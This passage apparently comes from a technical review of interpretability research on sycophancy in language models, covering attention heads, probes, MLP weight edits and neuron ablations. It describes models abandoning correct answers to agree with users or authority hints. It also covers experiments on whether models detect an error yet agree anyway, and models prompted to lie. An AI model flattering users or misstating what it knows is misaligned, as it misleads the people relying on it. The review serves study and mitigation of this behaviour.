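The query feature and the constant are the same for every option, so the option with the largest key feature gets the most attention. To check that the key feature controls the answer, the researchers removed it from all the keys and then added a large amount of it to one option's key. At the strongest setting they tabulate, Llama chose that option 56% of the time, and the other models chose it 76% to 90% of the time. When the researchers used random directions instead, the rate stayed at about 25%, the level expected if the intervention had no effect.

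The key feature changes because earlier heads bring information from the appeal to the option tokens. The researchers identified these heads by comparing each appeal with a version that replaced the wrong answer's name with a generic phrase, such as "a person" for Christopher Columbus. They kept only the generic versions that left the model's answer correct, then swapped the outputs of eight earlier heads between the two runs.

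In Llama, inserting the outputs from the original appeal closed 72% of the gap towards the wrong answer, and the reverse swap closed 46% of the gap towards the correct one. The figures were 32% and 26% in Qwen and 12% and 63% in Gemma, so eight heads account for only part of the effect. When the researchers patched an earlier layer but held the answer retrieval heads' attention fixed, much of the effect disappeared, which is good evidence that the earlier layers act by redirecting those heads.

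The mechanism works even when the appeal doesn't name the wrong answer. Replacing names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, lowered Llama's error rate under persuasion from 47% to 34%, but the same answer retrieval heads still had the largest effects in all four models.

### Whether the correct answer survives

Joswin and colleagues added a hint after the answer options in US medical licensing questions. The hint attributed a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The size of the physician's effect is hard to judge because the paper describes these as results on questions that the models answered correctly without a hint, yet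 puts accuracy without a hint at roughly 60%.

The logit lens showed the hinted letter moving permanently ahead of the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The researchers then trained linear and non-linear probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, and applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, probe accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the critical layer. The probes still worked on questions where Gemma had kept its answer. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer. They argue that the answer did not merely change form, because the non-linear probe failed too.

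The probes cannot establish that a hint removes the correct answer from the model's activations. When the model answers correctly without a hint, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so a probe trained on these runs can score well by detecting the model's choice. Such a probe will score near zero when a hint changes that choice and near 100% when the model resists, even if the correct answer survives elsewhere in the same vector. The non-linear probe has the same weakness because it was also trained only on runs without a hint, so it could not learn a different form that the answer might take in hinted runs. Probes trained on hinted runs would be a fairer test, though even their failure would apply only to the positions and types of probe tested.

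The order of the prompt also limits what the hint could erase. The hint comes after the options, so every vector up to the end of the last option is identical with and without it, including any information the model has computed there about the correct answer. The hint can displace the answer at the last token, but later heads can still attend to the earlier positions.

Many patching experiments can't distinguish redirection from erasure. Inserting a late state from the plain run should restore the correct answer in either case, because that state contains the answer. Patching attention has the same problem to some extent, since the plain run's attention pattern indicates which option is correct. Interventions that use nothing from a plain run can distinguish the two. If the user's claim only redirects the late heads, adjusting how they select an option should recover the correct answer.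 If the claim erases the answer everywhere in the model, the adjustment can steer the model away from the user's option, but the model can then only pick among the other three at chance.

Sun and colleagues report an experiment of this kind, designed as a defence. They froze the model and trained a small correction to the keys that the answer retrieval heads use. On held-out questions with appeals, accuracy rose from 49% to 90% in OLMo. If the correction had only replaced the user's option with a random guess among the others, accuracy would have reached about 66%, so OLMo must have retained much of the information needed to answer correctly. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Accuracy rose from 54% to 75% in Llama (guessing would give about 69%), from 52% to 75% in Qwen (about 68%) and from 68% to 80% in Gemma (about 78%). Guessing could explain these three results, because there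 were few test questions and the confidence intervals are wide.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes on the persuaded runs. On held-out questions, these distinguished the correct option from the one the user argued for with 81% to 90% accuracy. But a probe could reach this accuracy by detecting which option the appeal supports, without any information about which is true. Testing whether probes can distinguish the correct option from the two that nobody mentioned would be more informative.

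The main causal test by Joswin and colleagues is compatible with redirection. For each question, they took the last token's vector with the physician's hint, subtracted its vector without a hint, and added the difference to the run without a hint at the critical layer. This reproduces the hinted vector, so the test is ordinary patching. It switched between 63% and 82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference across questions instead switched at most 7%, which they take as evidence that the authority signal is specific to each question. But the average mixes hints towards A, B, C and D, which could cancel out. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would show whether the signal is as specific as they suggest.

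They also asked the models to reason in writing, and one of their examples supports redirection. Gemma correctly inferred that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in the urine. With the physician's hint, it gave the same reasoning but chose an option listing high bicarbonate. In another example the reasoning changed, and Qwen attributed a caramel-like odour to the wrong disease. These are selected cases, but they show that a model can choose the wrong option even when its knowledge is intact.

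### Whether claimed expertise matters

Wang and colleagues conclude that claimed expertise has almost no effect and that models do not represent it internally. They gave users a beginner, intermediate or advanced background and report differences of at most 4.4% within any model. Their table shows a larger difference for Pythia-6.9B, which agreed with beginners 51% of the time and advanced users 58% of the time. Still, agreement did not consistently increase with expertise across the seven models.

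Joswin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the prompts. Theirs described physicians and students, who hold recognised positions in the question's field, whereas the other study used general descriptions of competence, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. Joswin and colleagues also suggest that a model may discount "I am an expert" because any user can claim it, but give more weight to a prompt that describes someone else as an expert.

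The tables of Wang and colleagues support this last explanation. When the prompt described another person's expertise and belief, agreement rose between the beginner and advanced levels in all four instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.5% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 37.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
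| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 56.0% | 60.6% |

The three models without instruction tuning showed no steady increase. Expertise therefore affects instruction-tuned models when the claim is written in the third person, as the medical hints are. This effect is much smaller than the difference between hints attributed to a physician and to a first-year student, so the professional titles, the medical setting or the label "Hint" may account for the rest.

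The evidence that models do not represent expertise is also weak. Wang and colleagues projected last-layer vectors onto their main axes of variation and found that the three expertise levels overlapped, while prompts with no stated background formed a separate cluster. Those prompts lack the introductory description altogether, and this large difference could dominate the main axes and hide a smaller one between beginners and experts.

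*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) reports the same graded effect in 11 models across mathematical, legal and medical reasoning. This broadens the finding but does not independently confirm it, because the two papers share two authors. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the chosen answer in five models with 8 billion parameters. In four of them, the expert's claim contributed more, relative to the expert's biography, when the model agreed than when it resisted. Because every prompt included a biography, the comparison cannot show how much the credentials increased agreement.

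### Two stages of one process

In Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, Joswin and colleagues saw the hinted letter become dominant at the same layers where Chen, Ying and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. The apparent erasure may therefore be the normal retrieval step returning the wrong option.

Opinion heads could carry out the earlier half of this process. When the claim follows the options, these heads cannot change the options' keys, but they can change the vector at the last token, which determines the late heads' query. When the claim comes first, they can change the keys instead. Attention depends on both the query and the keys, so either change could make the late heads attend to the wrong option.

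The single-feature approximation treats the query as a common scale that cannot change the ranking of the options, so it covers only the claim's effect through the keys. Patching only the late heads' attention on prompts that put the user's opinion last would test the combined account directly. Restoring those heads' queries alone should then bring back the correct answer.

Sun and colleagues tested whether late heads select answers in general, using pairs of prompts in which added evidence changes the correct answer from "cannot be determined" to a specific person or group. They copied each head's output from the prompt with the evidence into the model's run on the prompt without it. In Llama and Gemma, the heads that respond to persuasion had the largest effect of any head, producing the evidence-based answer in 45% and 47% of pairs. OLMo's ranked second. Qwen's two heads ranked first and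 third, but changed the answer in only 6% and 1% of pairs. Ablating such a head would therefore interfere with a model's legitimate use of new information as well as its response to a misleading user.

The trained correction to the keys is gentler than ablation, and its training penalized changes to answers on plain prompts. It still changed about 4% to 5% of the answers that the models had got right on plain factual questions. The researchers trained another version for a task in which the model chooses the best of four web documents and one of them contains an instruction to select it. That version changed 18% to 32% of the models' choices even when no document contained such an instruction. Those changes are not necessarily mistakes, because the benchmark has no correct choice.

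## The important heads detect that the user is wrong

Pandey argues that models detect a user's mistake and agree anyway. In twelve open-weight models from five developers, the heads that respond when a user asserts something false are largely the same heads that respond to a false statement that isn't attributed to a user. A head that only copies an answer option, by contrast, would do so whether or not the model had detected the mistake. If Pandey is right, a fix could strengthen the model's existing error signal without removing the user's influence.

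### Comparing wrong opinions with correct ones

The experiments use trivia questions in a yes-or-no format. The user gives an answer, says they believe it, and asks "Am I correct?" The user's answer is wrong in one set of prompts and right in the other. Every prompt contains an opinion, so comparing the two sets cancels out anything the model does just because the user has one.

In a second task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, with no user involved. Pandey calls this task "factual lying", although a model that labels a false statement "false" is answering accurately. The two tasks use different questions, so shared subject matter cannot explain why they involve the same heads.

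For each task, Pandey measures how each head's contribution to the residual stream differs between the true and false versions, and ranks the heads by the length of this difference vector. The test then counts how many heads appear in the top K of both rankings.

Gemma-2-2B, for example, has 208 heads. With K set to 15, the two lists share 13 heads, whereas two random lists would share an average of

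15 × 15 / 208 ≈ 1.08

K is close to the square root of the number of heads in every model, so the overlap expected by chance is about one head. The ratio of actual to chance overlap rises from 12 in Gemma-2-2B to 56 in Llama-3.1-70B, but this is mostly because the larger model's lists are longer, which makes the ratio misleading across models of different sizes. The shared fraction is easier to compare, and ranges from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. The overlap persists after training that makes a model less sycophantic.

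The two tasks share more heads than their reliance on the same layers would explain. When Pandey shuffled the head labels within each layer, the real overlap remained far above chance in all eight models tested. Repeating the comparison on Natural Questions, a second trivia dataset, again gave 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B.

However, the ranking measures how much a head's output changes, and a large change may have little effect on the answer. Pandey therefore also ranked heads by activation patching in three of the smaller models. The two rankings correlated only moderately, at 0.41 to 0.61. With patching, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but it is weak evidence for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, the model where other researchers found the most compact set of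 opinion heads.

### What the shared heads write

The same head can serve different purposes in two tasks, so Pandey also measured the cosine similarity between each head's write directions on the two tasks. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across the top 20 heads, the average was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B but 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B, where a few heads' directions were somewhat opposite between tasks.

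Opinions show why the direction a head writes in is important. Pandey gave five models contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", which have no factual answer. Many of the same heads ranked highly again, but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (absolute cosine below 0.14). Zeroing the shared heads changed agreement with these claims only slightly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

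Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads do more than carry a single truth signal. It also means that an overlap in heads cannot show that two tasks share a signal, because opinions produce the same overlap without a shared signal. Evidence for a common error signal has to come from the directions and from interventions.

Pandey used path patching to measure the effect of individual head-to-head connections in three tasks: agreeing with a user, judging a statement, and lying on instruction. The effects correlated above 0.97 across tasks in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.988 and 0.995 in Phi-4. This is strong evidence that the tasks use the same connections. It is weaker evidence about what information those connections carry, because some pairs of heads influence each other more strongly than others and could do so in many tasks.

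A control task suggests that the shared signal is broader than factual error. Pandey used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's vectors into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, user agreement and statement judgement shared 41 of their top 100 features. The control task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, shared 24 with user agreement and 32 with statement judgement. All three overlaps are far above chance. Pandey infers that the model has general machinery for evaluation, with some emphasis on factual correctness.

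Through Gemma's output matrix, one end of the shared direction promotes words such as "neither" and "none", while the other promotes "yup" and "agreed". Pandey interprets this as an axis from endorsement to rejection, but a head that carried the model's upcoming reply would show much the same pattern.

Earlier components probably detect that the user is wrong, and the shared heads pass this information on. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong, so the difference must already be in the vectors at those positions. By contrast, a persuasive claim affects the answer retrieval heads of the previous section by changing where they attend.

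### Silencing the heads

If these heads signal to the rest of the model that the user is wrong, removing them should make the model more agreeable. Pandey zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, and agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

The table shows how silencing the shared heads changed the logit difference in five models. Positive values favour agreement. The control silences random heads matched for output magnitude.

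| Model | Shared heads silenced | Change from shared heads | Change from matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |

Gemma, Mixtral and Phi-4 behave as the account predicts. In Mistral, the shared heads have only slightly more effect than the random ones. In Qwen3-8B, agreement with wrong users falls by 61 percentage points instead of rising. Pandey attributes the changes of sign to differences in the models' initial balance between agreement and disagreement. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong user before the intervention, so its rate could not have risen, but that does not explain the large fall. The shared heads seem to support agreement in this model.

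The factual task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 50% both before and after the intervention, which is what a model would score if it gave the same reply to every statement. Its unchanged score therefore doesn't show whether the intervention preserved its knowledge. Gemma's 69% is informative because it is above chance.

Silencing these heads left Gemma's accuracy stable, even though Pandey selected them partly because they respond to false statements when the model is judging statements. Gemma must therefore be able to judge statements without them, perhaps because other components carry the same information. Or the heads may carry a tendency to reject what the user proposes, which would matter for answering "Am I correct?" but not for labelling a statement. Pandey's summary that the circuit "controls deference, not knowledge" fits this second possibility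 better than the idea that the heads detect errors.

The rise to 81% is similarly ambiguous. Without the heads, Gemma may have lost the information that the user is wrong, or it may have become more likely to say "yes" to anyone who asks for confirmation. Measuring how often it agrees with users who are right would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads carry only an error signal, silencing them should have little effect when the user is right.

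### Why silencing opinion heads has the opposite effect

Silencing the opinion heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues identified makes a model less sycophantic, while silencing Pandey's shared heads makes most of the models tested more sycophantic. These results are compatible because the two studies compare different pairs of prompts.

| | Chen, Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | No opinion and a wrong opinion | A correct opinion and a wrong opinion |
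| What stays the same | The question and its options | The presence of a user who states an opinion |
| What the comparison isolates | The effect of adding the user's opinion | Whether the opinion is true, or whether the model accepts it |
| Form of the reply | An answer letter, in the main experiments | Yes or no |
| Effect of silencing the heads | Less agreement | More agreement in most models |

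Suppose a model's reply depends on one signal that favours the user's answer and another that marks it as wrong. Opinion heads supply the first signal, so silencing them would make the model less likely to change its answer. Silencing the heads that carry the error signal would make a change more likely, because the signal favouring the user's answer would remain without the one that counteracts it. Pandey's comparison might not pick out a head that only identified the user's preferred answer, since both prompts contain one.

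Chen, Ying and colleagues similarly object that the heads Pandey finds probably reflect truthfulness and do not carry the user's opinion, because Pandey finds them by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions. This is a fair objection to the idea that a user's view enters the model through the shared heads. It does not count against Pandey's claim that the heads carry an error signal, since that is also a claim about truth.

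The second, more damaging criticism from Chen, Ying and colleagues is that studies of sycophancy have rarely separated the heads that carry an opinion from those that output the answer. In their own experiments, they separated opinion from answer by swapping the option labels. In Pandey's prompts, the right reply is "no" to a false opinion and "yes" to a true one, so truth and reply usually change together. A comparable control for these yes-or-no prompts would be to have the user ask "Am I wrong?", which makes "yes" the right reply to a false opinion. This wording should reverse the output of a head that carries the reply but leave the output of a head that signals falsehood unchanged.

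If both accounts are right, error-signalling heads should get negative scores in the patching experiments of Chen, Ying and colleagues. Restoring such a head to its state before the user spoke should remove its error signal and push the model further towards the wrong answer. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could check whether Pandey's shared heads score negatively in that model.

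### Whether the model knows and agrees anyway

An error signal in the model does not establish that the model detected the user's error when it agreed. Gemma-2-2B disagreed with 72% of the users who gave wrong answers, so an average over all those prompts could show a strong error signal even if the signal were weak or missing on the 28% where the model agreed. There is some reason to expect this difference, because the probes that Joswin and colleagues trained to find the correct answer worked when a model rejected a misleading hint and failed when it followed the hint.

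In one analysis, Pandey separates the two outcomes and uses the logit lens to track how far each reply leads its opposite through the layers. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between runs that end in disagreement and runs that end in agreement is widest before the final layer and then narrows. Pandey interprets this as detection followed by a late override. But a gap between the two groups cannot show that the agreeing runs ever favoured disagreement, because it might equally mean that the runs had already diverged by then. To support Pandey's interpretation, the agreeing runs on their own would have to favour disagreement in earlier layers and then switch to agreement.

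Results from Qwen3-8B are better evidence of a signal that the model fails to act on. Pandey trained a probe to distinguish wrong from correct user opinions, then tested it on false and true statements presented without a user, where it reached an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance. Since Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong user, the probe cannot have learned to tell "yes" replies from "no" replies. It could still have learned how close the model came to disagreeing.

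Despite that signal, Qwen3-8B is not a clear example of a model that knows the user is wrong and agrees anyway. It scored no better than chance on true-or-false statements even with no user to please, so it failed to use the signal there too. If a model approves every statement, it isn't giving up a right answer when it agrees with a user.

Pandey also claims that the error-detecting heads drive the agreement. Pandey tested this by ablating every attention head and then restoring the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads was enough to bring sycophancy on those prompts back to the intact model's rate of 32%. In Phi-4, restoring one head raised the rate from 1% to 41%.

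The Phi-4 result overshoots the intact model, which agrees with wrong users only 1% of the time. One head can evidently push the model towards "yes" when all the other attention heads are disabled. Gemma-2-2B also overshoots, peaking at 58%. When the rest of Gemma is working, silencing the shared heads increases agreement, so their overall effect there is to reduce it.

Some researchers had concluded that models "lie" when a probe of their internal state classifies statements as true or false more accurately than their own output does. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) question this inference and ask whether the disagreement can arise in other ways. One possibility is that a sycophantic model is uncertain. It may have some evidence that a claim is false, treat the user's assertion as evidence that it is true, and side with the user.

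Shapira and colleagues argue for an account of this kind, in which models revise their answers in response to any claim that seems informative. They asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) difficult multiple-choice questions. The models followed wrong answers from external sources as well as from users, and did so more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's answer.

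The researchers also tested whether models agree in order to please the user. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. If a model internally rejected the user's claim but agreed to gain approval, it should have agreed less when the user could not see the answer. The user's claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions, and the researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer.

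This counts against a version of Pandey's account in which models deliberately hide what they know from the user. The test is somewhat weaker because both prompts told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score, which could reduce any incentive to please. The test also doesn't rule out a more mechanical version, in which the user's claim overrides an error signal inside the network regardless of the audience, and the model need not have settled on the right answer first.

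### How far truth signals carry over to sycophancy

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly fail to detect sycophantic answers, which they should detect if one signal marks false statements everywhere. The training statements were of several types, including definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others. On sycophancy, probes trained on these four types reached an AUROC of only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. The figure was 0.74 in both base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants.

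Ying and colleagues built sycophancy examples that avoid a weakness in Pandey's comparison. They first recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. Each example has two versions, and the model agrees with the user in both. In one, the user prefers the model's original answer, and in the other, the user prefers a different answer and the model switches to it. The examples therefore separate sincere agreement from agreement that contradicts the model's earlier answer. The labels depend on the model's original answer rather than on whether the user is right, but the results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model first answered correctly.

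A probe trained directly on these examples could distinguish the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly. This is better evidence than Pandey's that a model represents something about its own sycophancy, because the probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement alone. However, Ying and colleagues took their activations from the model's reply, whereas Pandey trained probes on the last prompt token, before the reply begins. The signal that Ying and colleagues found might appear only once the model has started to state an answer that conflicts with its knowledge. It could also reflect confidence, since a model may be more confident when the user confirms its answer than when it switches to the user's answer.

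A common truth direction could exist despite the poor transfer. A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets together worked well on every type of truth, including sycophancy. But the model may not use that direction. Adding a general truth direction to Llama-8B's activations weakened its preference for correct answers on a separate set of factual questions, while most directions specific to one type of truth strengthened it. The sycophancy direction weakened it more than the general one did. All these effects were small. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones that the model uses separately.

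Pandey reports much better transfer, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey's explanation is that probes trained on the full residual stream also pick up features specific to one task, which makes their weight vectors nearly perpendicular and hides the component they share. This does not explain the difference, because Pandey's successful probes were also trained on the full residual stream. Nearly perpendicular weights also don't reliably indicate poor transfer. Ying and colleagues found that probes for definitional and empirical truth had a cosine similarity near zero, yet the definitional probe detected empirical falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.99. Similarity predicted transfer well only after they weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary in each direction.

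The difference in examples is a more likely explanation. When a model rejects most wrong opinions, a probe trained on Pandey's prompts can succeed by detecting that the model is about to say "no", and the same cue helps with true-or-false statements. Ying and colleagues' matched examples remove that cue. Qwen3-8B doesn't fit this explanation well, since it agreed with everyone and its probe still transferred.

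Poor transfer also occurs outside sycophancy. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers prompted open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

Combining the two methods would test more directly whether models detect an error and agree anyway. Researchers could record the output of Pandey's shared heads at the last prompt token for the matched examples. The model agrees with the user in both versions, so a difference in output would show that the model detects the conflict before it begins its reply. Replacing that output with its value from the other version would then show whether the signal affects a model that is about to agree with an error.

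## The mechanism lies in MLP neurons or a single weight matrix

Some researchers look for the cause of sycophancy in the MLPs instead of the attention heads. The boldest claim comes from two ICML 2026 abstracts. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* reports that in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, sycophancy runs through the strongest directions of a single MLP weight matrix. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* describes how to find that matrix and how far to edit it.

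### The strongest direction in one matrix

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simpler maps:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and writes the result along an output direction u. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the directions in the first few terms span the "dominant singular subspace". Suppose σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 1. An input with 0.5 along v₁ and 2 along v₂ produces 5 along u₁ and 2 along u₂. Shrinking σ₁ by a fifth reduces the 5 to 4 and leaves the 2 unchanged.

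Noël chooses the layer from the weights alone, using a spectral signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Such ratios generally compare the leading singular values with the many small ones. The edit then compresses the dominant direction, without training or example prompts. Its strength, α, should stay far below 1/SNR, so with an SNR of 20, α should be much smaller than 0.05.

Compression lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the direction raised the rate by 18 points on "otherwise neutral inputs". That increase is harder to interpret because the model has nothing to agree with when a prompt contains no opinion.

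Aggressive compression also harmed other abilities, though the harm was not simply proportional to the amount of compression. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, Noël found an edit that reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. It is unclear from the abstracts how much other abilities declined in the other models, or whether the largest reductions in sycophancy came from edits within the safe limit.

Editing one layer failed only in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël attributes this to compliance being spread across many singular directions, and says the failure was predicted in advance from the weights. Noël also describes this model as the only one in the set that uses sliding-window attention in every layer, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text. With only one exception, we can't tell which of its features explains the failure. Chen, Ying and colleagues found a fairly compact set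 of opinion heads in the instruction-tuned version of this model, so a few heads can evidently carry the user's opinion even when no single MLP matrix controls the response to it.

### Missing controls for the matrix edit

Neither abstract mentions a control that compresses a random direction, or the dominant direction of another layer, equally strongly. Such a control matters because compressing a dominant direction might make a model less sycophantic simply by making it worse at using its prompt. In LLaMA3-8B, *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that the dominant singular directions of the MLP matrices are strongly associated with general abilities, and that repeated edits make a model collapse by corrupting them.

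If each question offers two answers, a model that has started guessing will pick the user's answer about half the time. A fall of 77 points must end at 23% or lower, so guessing cannot explain it, though it could explain a fall of 31 points.

A random control would not be enough on its own, as an experiment in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) illustrates. The researchers steered SmolLM3-3B along a sycophancy direction at layer 15 on 300 questions with options A and B. Steering away from sycophancy lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1.33, but steering towards it also lowered them, by 1.00. Both effects were far larger than those of random directions of the same magnitude, which changed the log-odds by only about 0.1 on average. However, the sycophancy direction mainly shifted the model's preference between the letters A and B, by more than 3 on a log scale. When the researchers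 steered only the assistant's part of the text, it affected sycophancy no more than a random direction did.

Noël's edit changes weights rather than activations, so it may not have this problem. But a forced-choice score needs both checks before it can support the claim that one direction mediates sycophancy.

### Retraining a few per cent of the MLP

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) identify the parts of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B whose activity predicts sycophancy, then retrain only those parts.

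They took questions from public datasets and had Google's Gemini answer each one with and without a false belief in the prompt. One question was what the German Die Brücke artists are associated with. In the altered version, an expert panel has "unanimously identified Impressionist painters as the answer", and the sycophantic reply calls the artists Impressionists instead of Expressionists. Another model checked that the replies meant to be sycophantic were, and that the others were not.

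The researchers then ran sparse autoencoders on the vectors entering the MLPs and summarised each feature by its mean and maximum over the text. Using features from several layers together, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the sycophantic examples from the others. They passed the probe's weights back through the autoencoder's decoder to get a score for every coordinate of each MLP's input. They ranked the scores across all the chosen layers and kept the highest until these made up 20% of the total absolute value. This selected 3.2% of what the paper calls neurons in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model.

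The "neurons" that O'Brien and colleagues select are positions in the MLP's input vector. The term normally means the MLP's internal units, each of which reads the whole input vector and writes to the whole output vector. For each selected position, the researchers unfreeze the weights through which every internal unit reads from it and writes back to it. The edit changes a small share of the weights but affects every internal unit in the chosen layers.

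During fine-tuning, only the selected weights change, because a mask sets the gradients of all others to zero. The model trains on non-sycophantic replies to prompts that contain a false belief. The loss includes an entropy term and a penalty for drifting from the original model's output probabilities.

In the example, the sycophantic and non-sycophantic cases differ in the prompt as well as the reply, so the probe could separate them by detecting that someone has stated a belief, whether or not the model deferred to it. This weakness affects the selection. The paper also reports conflicting accuracies for the probe, 93% to 100% in one place and about 80% in another.

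The table compares each model before and after tuning. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP (language-processing research) | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| PHIL (philosophy) | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| POLI (politics) | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| Open-ended sycophancy | 37.0% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
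| Syco-Bench: siding with the user over a friend | −0.28 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Syco-Bench: mirroring the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| Syco-Bench: favouring the user's ideas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Syco-Bench: accepting delusions | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

Both models became more accepting of delusional statements. The paper's tables show that both also became more sycophantic about politics, although its text says that POLI improved. The contradiction would disappear if the POLI and PHIL figures for the tuned models had been swapped by mistake. Politics would then have improved slightly or moderately, and the gain on philosophy would be much smaller, with the 2B model falling only from 90% to 80%. The text also reports a decrease in open-ended sycophancy, which doesn't appear in either model's results.

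A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on a choice between two answers, but so would one that always chose the same letter. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training so few neurons can easily cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses things it had learned, but they don't report results on a benchmark of general ability. These tests also don't measure how often a model gives up a right answer, since many of the questions about philosophy and politics have no agreed answer.

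### Whether the selected neurons matter

Fine-tuning 48 attention heads, one of the paper's baselines, barely changed the NLP score in either model. This result doesn't clearly favor MLPs over heads, because the two methods used different training data. The head training followed the pinpoint tuning procedure of Chen, Huang and colleagues, which targets pushback, and used data generated with a Llama model. The MLP training used false beliefs stated in the prompt, which is closer to what the benchmarks test. A fair comparison would train both sets of components on the same examples.

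Another baseline was fine-tuning the models on synthetic examples that teach them to separate a claim's truth from the user's view. This reduced the 2B model's NLP score to 49%, about as far as the MLP method did, but did not change the 9B model's score.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers tuned MLP weights selected with a second probe, which they trained on the ordinary vectors without the autoencoder. They report that this probe's highest weights differ strongly from those of the autoencoder probe. Yet the 2B model's NLP score fell to 50.3%, almost the same as with the original selection, and the 9B model's fell to 79.9%, slightly lower than with the original selection. If two quite different selections work about equally well, the training data may matter more than which weights are tuned. The paper doesn't include a random selection of the same size, which would test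 this.

### Neurons that favour "No" over "Yes"

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, offer better evidence that particular neurons affect the behaviour, and these are neurons in the usual sense. They compare a prompt containing a wrong premise with one containing a correct premise, and score each neuron by

importance = direct push on the logits of "No" relative to "Yes" × change in the neuron's activation

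A neuron therefore ranks highly if it responds to the change of premise and its output favours one of the two replies.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 147,000 MLP neurons, on 30 questions it had answered correctly. The user replied "Are you sure?" and proposed a wrong answer. The model gave in on 36.7% of the questions before the researchers zeroed 20 neurons and on none afterward. With so few questions, the true rate after zeroing could still be as high as 10%. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing 50 neurons reduced the rate from 60% to 16.7%.

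Removing neurons from the same ranking also stopped the 2B model from correcting users. On 200 prompts that contained a common misconception, the model corrected 51.5% before the researchers zeroed ten neurons and none afterward. Doubling the output of ten neurons raised the correction rate to 88% in the 2B model and from 49% to 63% in the 4B model.

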